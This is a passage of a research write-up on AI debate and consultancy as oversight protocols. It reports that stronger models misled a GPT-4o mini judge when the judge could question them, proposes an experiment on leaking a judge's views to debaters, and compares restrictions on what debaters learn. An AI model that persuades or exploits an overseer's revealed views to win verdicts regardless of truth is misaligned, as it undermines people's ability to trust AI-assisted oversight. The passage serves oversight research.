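The logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is zero, so the researchers used a version based on squared errors in their experiment. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>), which ranges from −2 to 2. They tested it on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models arguing.

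| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone, with no arguments | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with the judge's questions, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

A score of 1.4 in debate means that the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 85% on average. In consultancy, the judge's confidence in a consultant was only 14 to 18 percentage points higher when the consultant was right than when the consultant was wrong. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that exchanging questions made this judge easier to manipulate, because a single argument without questions did much less harm.

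The questions may not be the whole explanation. Consultants had more turns than the models that made a single argument and, unlike those models, were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds of consultancy made AI judges more accurate, which suggests that questioning doesn't always harm such judges. Still, a weak judge seems to run a real risk of being misled when it questions a persuasive expert with no opponent to rebut it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues didn't test a debate in which the judge could ask questions.

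### An experiment that would settle the trade-off

The fair test of questions proposed earlier would randomly assign judges to static or interactive debates on contested claims, with debaters that try to exploit what they learn. The test needs a second variable to separate the benefit of questions from the harm of revealing the judge's views to the debaters. Within each format, researchers would randomize whether both debaters see a neutral interviewer's record of the judge's answer, confidence and reasons. Half of the judges would start with a true belief about the subject and half with a false one.

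When the debaters already have the record of the judge's views, the judge's questions can reveal little more, so the effect of letting the judge speak is mostly the benefit of questions. When the record is hidden, the effect combines that benefit with the harm from leaking the judge's views. Suppose letting the judge speak raises accuracy from 66% to 72% with the record disclosed, but only from 70% to 71% with it hidden. The leak would then lower accuracy by about 5 points, the difference between the two gains. This estimate assumes that questions are equally useful in both cases, although debaters who have read the judge's reasons may need fewer questions.

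Researchers should report results separately for judges who began with true beliefs and those who began with false ones. A design that raised accuracy by 10 points in one group and lowered it by 10 in the other would look harmless on average. They should also report the agent score difference, which can change even when verdicts don't. If the judge's average credence in the correct answer fell from 75% to 60%, accuracy might stay the same, but the score difference under squared error would fall from 1.0 to 0.4. This would give a debater in training less incentive to defend the correct answer.

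The experiment would need about 2,500 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of letting judges speak, averaged over both disclosure conditions. Detecting a 10-point loss from a leak would take the same number, and detecting a 5-point loss would take about 10,000. By comparison, Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts in their final human experiment, and Carro and colleagues had 507 human participants. Researchers could test AI judges first, but those results might not carry over to people.

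No published study seems to have varied both the judge's freedom to speak and the debaters' knowledge of the judge's views, though past studies cover parts of this design. Khan and colleagues compared static and interactive debate, but their judges had no strong views. Rahman and colleagues compared debaters with and without a profile of the judge, but used only AI judges. Carro and colleagues recorded people's beliefs and hid them from the debaters, but used only static debates.

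### The restrictions compared

In this table, E marks an entry that rests at least partly on evidence, and R marks one that rests on reasoning alone.

| Restriction | What it hides | What still leaks or remains exploitable | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent judge | Everything the judge would have said (R) | Biases that most judges share (E) | No loss of accuracy on story questions (E); perhaps more on contested ones (R) |
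| Questions allowed, credences sealed | The judge's exact confidence and its changes (R) | Leanings shown by questions (E) | A signal of which points succeeded (R) |
| Debaters barred from questioning the judge | Answers to leading questions (R) | Reactions to trial framings (R) | Useful questions about the judge's situation (R) |
| Same fixed questions for every judge | The judge's own choice and wording (R) | Biases that most judges share (E) | Follow-up questions and corrections of misreadings (R) |
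| Neutral record of values for both sides | The judge's running verdict (R) | The judge's values, with no loss of accuracy among AI judges (E) | Arguments that both debaters avoid (R) |
| One party asks, another decides | The decider's own doubts (R) | Views that the two parties share (R) | No significant loss in consultancy (E); untested in debate |
| Jury with silent members | The silent members' doubts (R) | Views that the members share (R) | Several people's time, though voting can raise accuracy (E) |
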